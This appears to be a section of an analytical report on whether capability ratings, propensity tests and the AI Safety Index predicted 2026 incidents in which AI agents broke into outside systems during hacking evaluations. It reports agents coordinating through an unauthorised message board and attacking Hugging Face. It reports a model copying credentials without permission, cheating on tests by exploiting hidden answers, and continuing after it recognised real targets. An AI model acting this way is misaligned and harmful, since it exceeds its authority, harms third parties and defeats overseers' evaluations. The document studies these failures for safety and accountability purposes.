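Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of solving each one. A single agent completes the attack about once in 100,000 tries. If 100 agents try each step independently and share what they find, the chance that the group completes all five is about 99.99%. Real agents running on the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so sharing would help less, but a test of single agents could still badly underestimate what a large group can do.

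OpenAI designed the framework to predict catastrophes, and the break-in was far smaller than that. Judging the framework by the break-in is a little like judging DASH, which drew on research into murder and serious violence, by whether it predicts a black eye. But the break-in was the same kind of event as the disasters the cybersecurity rating covers, and smaller events of the same kind are often the best evidence available.

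### What a model can do and what it does

A capability rating describes what a model can do when asked, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Sol and judged that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if it already had access and was directed to attack. No one had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so forecasting the break-in also required an estimate of propensity.

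After the incident, OpenAI built a test that uses ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, it found that the rate of attacks on systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use, rather than the research set-up. A reduction of that size would take a model from attacking such systems in 10% of runs to fewer than 0.1%. The model's cybersecurity rating would be the same under both set-ups. Even a much smaller difference would show that the rating leaves out the important effect of instructions and software on the model's behaviour.

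Agents' use of the message board also depended on the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it let some reason for far longer than it allows for any customer.

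A propensity score would therefore have been useful only if it was measured under conditions like those it was used to predict. A score measured in ordinary customer use might have been very low and accurate for customers, yet still have been a bad forecast for agents working on impossible tasks with reduced safeguards.

The number of agents would also have made a low score misleading. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board. With *p* for that chance and *n* for the number of agents, the chance that at least one of them starts a board is

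$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.0002)^{20{,}000} \approx 98\%$$

A trial with 500 agents would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Once one board exists, other agents can find it and join, so the agents no longer act independently. If there were 20,000 agents, as assumed above, more than 96% never joined the attack.

Two of the research categories in OpenAI's framework mention propensity, and a High cybersecurity rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal deployment. Running tens of thousands of agents is arguably large-scale use, but OpenAI reduced the safeguards in these tests to measure what the models could do. The strongest protections required by the ratings applied mainly to deployment, but the harm occurred during testing.

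Sol's system card also contained evidence more relevant to the July incident than the rating was. OpenAI forecast that Sol would overstep more often than GPT-5.5 and reported that the problem could be worse when Sol's instructions stressed persistence. In one case, to keep a job running, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. It also reasoned more than GPT-5.5 about how tests would grade it, and did this especially often on impossible coding tasks. But OpenAI described the overall rate of misaligned behaviour as low, and had never seen Sol misbehave as part of a broader misaligned plan.

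### Cheating as an earlier warning

On 26 June, METR (2026) published its own evaluation of Sol. It had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it exploited a test environment to learn about hidden tests and extracted source code that gave away an expected answer. The estimated time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

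| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The result was nearly useless as a capability score, but the cheating itself was informative. Two weeks later, agents attacked a real company while trying to cheat on a different test.

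METR did not predict the attack. It focused on ability because it thought this was the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. It found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected it and would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would have worried more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, because it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

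The events of July weaken this reassurance. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI did not connect the two until the next day. METR's argument evidently did not hold for these tests, though it may still hold for models in everyday use inside OpenAI, since the monitoring of those models had impressed METR.

The cheating rate is not a validated warning sign. METR measured it on Sol, but the internal model did most of the damage, and METR notes that the rate also depends on how testers word their instructions. Nobody has published how often a high cheating rate precedes an attack on outside systems. Still, the rate was a good enough reason to check whether a hacking test was isolated, because such a check takes little work compared with dealing with a break-in.

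The most specific warnings came from inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several of them. According to OpenAI, the sequence was:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the later response did not grasp the significance |
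| 27 June | Suspicious network activity from an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal service | Staff repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |

These were smaller events of the same kind as the break-in, and some came from the same benchmark. In this way they resemble the earlier releases from the stack at Texas City. They were much more specific than the unease of the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. A better score might have helped, but OpenAI also needed someone to connect the reports and decide when to stop.

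### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main internal model on 25 July and delayed its largest training runs. It also blocked ExploitGym and began building more isolated sandboxes with tighter limits on internet access. It promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and more computing power for monitoring agents' written reasoning, and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities when safeguards could not keep up. These measures can protect people during testing, before a model has a rating.

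The new propensity test covers part of what the capability rating missed. But like other tests written after an incident, it is weaker evidence about other ways agents might exceed their authority.

Training records might give earlier warnings. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that led to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Some had earned rewards by doing so, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found this trend after using hindsight to improve its monitors. To learn whether the trend is a useful predictor, researchers would have to measure it in many training runs, including those of models that later behaved well.

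Outsiders can't work out what caused the behaviour without much more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. For deeper investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This could help separate the effects of training from the effects of impossible tasks and contact with other agents.

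## Company safety grades and the incidents of 2026

On 7 July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year, graded nine companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI received the second-best grade, a C. Four days later, agents began taking over parts of Hugging Face's systems, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Unlike a capability rating, which describes one model, these grades describe a whole company, including its policies, its published reports and its treatment of employees who raise concerns.

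### How nine companies got their grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, past incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, who makes decisions about risk |
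| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models in internal use |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the instructions given to models, reporting serious incidents |

The evidence came mostly from public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew well. The institute converted the letters to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

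Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator in a domain matters. Suppose a company earns 4.0 for benchmarks and 0 for its incident record. A reviewer who gives benchmarks three quarters of the weight will award 3.0, a B, and one who gives them a quarter will award 1.0, a D. The average is a C, though neither reviewer gave that grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often an average hides this kind of disagreement.

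These are the results, with three of the six domains:

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
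| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F | F | D- | No |

The institute seems to round down when it turns scores into letters. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades, and only Mistral would fail. It would also give OpenAI the C+ that appears in one passage of the institute's report, instead of the C on the scorecard.

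The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, though Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't submit answers. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also supplies evidence that can raise a grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It can't assess some important safeguards, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft.

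The institute also says that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, and that readers should treat benchmark results as a minimum standard. One of the benchmarks is HELM Safety. Stewart and colleagues found that three of its four refusal datasets barely distinguished most models from one another.

### Break-ins at the two best-graded companies

Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had entered real systems.

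All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and find hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Continued in all four runs |
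| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The earliest incident was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told to attack and wrongly believed the targets were simulated. This explanation is plausible for most of the behaviour, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognized that the systems were real and carried on.

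On 31 July, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the second major AI lab that month to disclose real-world hacking by its models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

Counting only those two disclosures, the two companies with known break-ins had the two best grades. The chance that two companies picked at random from the nine would be the top two is 1 in 36. The correlation between a company's score and having a known break-in is 0.80, so someone who took the numbers at face value might conclude that a good safety grade signals a higher risk of a break-in.

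Adding one case weakens the pattern considerably. During training, an Alibaba agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and used Alibaba's computers to mine cryptocurrency, all without instructions. It isn't known to have entered another organisation's systems, but a slightly broader definition would include it. The three companies would then rank first, second and sixth, and three companies chosen at random would be at least that concentrated near the top about one time in 12.

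### Why better grades went with more known break-ins

The Hugging Face attack and all three of Anthropic's incidents happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. Such tests earn credit under risk assessment, particularly if the company tries hard to bring out a model's full ability. A company that never runs them will tend to get a worse grade, but it avoids the risk of a break-in during testing. Its models may still break into systems later, when customers use them.

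The number of tests a company runs also affects its chance of having an incident. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 runs. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 2% chance of at least one incident, compared with 95% for a company that ran as many as Anthropic did.

The public also learns only of incidents that somebody finds and publishes:

$$\text{known incidents} = \text{runs} \times \text{incidents per run} \times \text{share found and published}$$

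Suppose two companies have these figures:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 3 | 20 |
| Incidents that occur | 3 | 4 |
| Share found and published | 90% | 10% |
| Known incidents, on average | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Company B's agents are almost seven times as likely as Company A's to cause an incident in any one run, but the public hears of almost seven times as many incidents at Company A. If the index rewards A for its openness, the company with the safer agents gets the better grade but also has more known incidents.

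Anthropic's case fits this explanation well. It had the highest grade for information sharing, and its incidents became known because it searched its own records. Otherwise, the break-ins might still be unknown. Removing information sharing from the average would not solve the problem. Recalculating the overall scores from the other five letter grades leaves the top four companies in the same order, partly because reviewers rely on public evidence in every domain.

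Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all rank below Meta and publish open models, which anyone can download and run. If a downloaded model breaks into a system, its developer may never learn of it, and the incident may not appear under the developer's name.

Anthropic's first incident, an April break-in, took place before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the reviewers couldn't have known about it. Their grade can't have forecast the break-in, because it was issued in July. If Anthropic had found the break-in in May, the reviewers might have lowered the company's grade for current harms, or credited its response, as they did with Alibaba.

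### Which incidents to count

The companies rank differently on other kinds of harm. The incident records that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers include no break-ins by models from Google or Meta, but Google's entry includes a March 2026 lawsuit in which a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot drove his son to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline many times.

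Meta's entry includes a New Mexico jury's finding that the company misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, with penalties of $375 million. Whether the verdict counts as an AI incident is debatable, because Meta had asked the court to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. For xAI, the institute cites an estimate that its Grok model created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children.

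Reviewers mentioned sexual images of children when they explained xAI's F for current harms, so those images can't also serve as independent evidence that the grade predicts harm. The indicator for past incidents was new in this edition.

The records also mix harm caused by models with attacks on the companies themselves. In Mistral's only case, hackers stole its source code. Anthropic's cases include a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 to attack about thirty targets. Claude entered a few of the targets' systems, but it was following its users' instructions.

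### What incident databases miss

A researcher who wanted a more complete count would probably turn to a public incident database. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) explain that the best-known databases depend on voluntary submissions, have little support from companies, and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses may be especially useful for forecasting, as the earlier releases at Texas City were, but outsiders seldom see them. If one of Anthropic's models had reached the internet and found nothing to attack, only Anthropic or Irregular could have reported it.

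Legal duties to report incidents are recent and vary by jurisdiction, so the number of incidents a company reports depends partly on which laws apply to it. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such duties specifically for general-purpose AI, and the European duty was not yet in effect. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, which would not necessarily reveal a break-in.

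Even a published incident can be hard to count or date. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a database entry dated 1 September for events between April and July. Someone sorting by entry date would place the first break-in almost five months late. The single entry also covers three incidents, six runs and at least 15 affected computers, and a study could reasonably count any of these.

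Severity ratings are another source of error. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses AI models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. As a check, two human experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the MIT team calls "Fair". If 0.31 is the reliability of one expert's ratings, even a perfect predictor of true severity would correlate with those ratings at only about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). A predictor that correlates with true severity at 0.5 would correlate with the ratings at only 0.28. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but a study that weights incidents by severity would need several raters.

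### A fair test of the grades

To find out whether the grades predict break-ins, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose an edition and keep its grades fixed, whatever happens later.
2. Define the incident before looking at any data. One possible definition is that a company's model entered another organisation's system without that organisation's permission, and that no user had asked it to attack a real target.
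3. Count only incidents that happen after the edition's publication, by the date of the event, and wait at least a year for late discoveries.
4. Collect the number of agent runs at each company, in testing and in use, and record which reporting duties apply.
5. Have people who don't know the grades decide which events meet the definition.
6. Compare the grades with simpler predictors, such as the ability of a company's models.

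A standard model for such counts is

$$\text{expected known incidents} = \text{runs} \times e^{\,a + b \times \text{grade} + c \times \text{duty}}$$

Here *duty* is 1 for a company that must report such incidents and 0 otherwise, and *b* measures how the incident rate varies with the grade. If *b* is −0.69, the rate halves with each extra grade point, and if *b* is 0, the rate does not vary with the grade. The model corrects for legal duties to report but not for a company's willingness to search its records, which is likely to be related to its grade. Independent auditors who searched every company's records in the same way would largely solve that problem.

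The small number of incidents is a bigger obstacle to testing whether the grades predict incidents. If better-graded companies had half the incident rate of the others, and both groups did the same number of runs, researchers would need about 70 independent incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's three incidents were not fully independent, because they all involved the same misunderstanding about internet access.

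Nine companies is also a very small sample. If researchers found a correlation of −0.3 between grades and incident rates, which would modestly favour the index, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.80 to +0.45. Combining several editions of the index would add less information than it seems to, because most of the companies are the same and their grades change slowly.

The 2025 editions allow a rough test that solves only the timing problem. The Winter 2025 edition is the better choice because it came out in December, before any of the break-ins, and had no separate indicator for past incidents. It covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two with known break-ins, shared the highest grade. Comparing each of them with each of the other six gives 12 pairs, and someone who expected the break-in at the company with the worse grade would have been wrong about all of them.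 The Summer 2025 edition, which Hardin (2025) announced for the institute that July, would allow a longer follow-up but covered only seven companies.

This attempt shows that freezing the grades is not enough. It doesn't show that companies with low grades are safer, because it has no figures for the number of runs and doesn't correct for differences in how much companies disclose. Researchers need every company to publish figures like Anthropic's, with the number of runs reviewed as well as the incidents found.

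### Grades for practices, read as grades for safety

The index's best defence is that it was meant to assess how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, as the institute says, and not to predict accidents. It can be useful for that purpose whether or not its grades are related to break-ins. For example, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. Readers can hold the companies to account for this without knowing whether it will lead to an accident.

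Anthropic's disclosure could count in the index's favour. A high grade for information sharing implies that a company will publish bad news, and Anthropic did so when the affected organisations had noticed nothing. But this is one case, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Counting how often companies disclose incidents before outsiders do would test that grade better than counting accidents.

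The defence is less convincing for the overall grade. Few readers will study 37 indicators, and a letter grade under the title "AI Safety Index" looks like a rating of how safe a company is. The Future of Life Institute encouraged this reading in *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), its newsletter on an earlier edition.

Some journalists have read the grades this way. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a news agency story, calls the index a "safety ranking" and swaps the places of DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also reports Mistral's objection that the framework doesn't suit a developer of open models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted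 Mistral many times but got no answer to the survey.

Others have kept closer to what the reviewers assessed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focuses on the weakened promises and concludes that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments have replaced them. The institute similarly tells policymakers that companies' safety claims need outside verification, and it asks regulators how to make the index more useful to them.

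eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. It recommends treating them as a guide to a supplier's governance. Buyers should also ask for current test results and plans for handling incidents, and then decide whether the supplier's controls suit the work they want the model to do.
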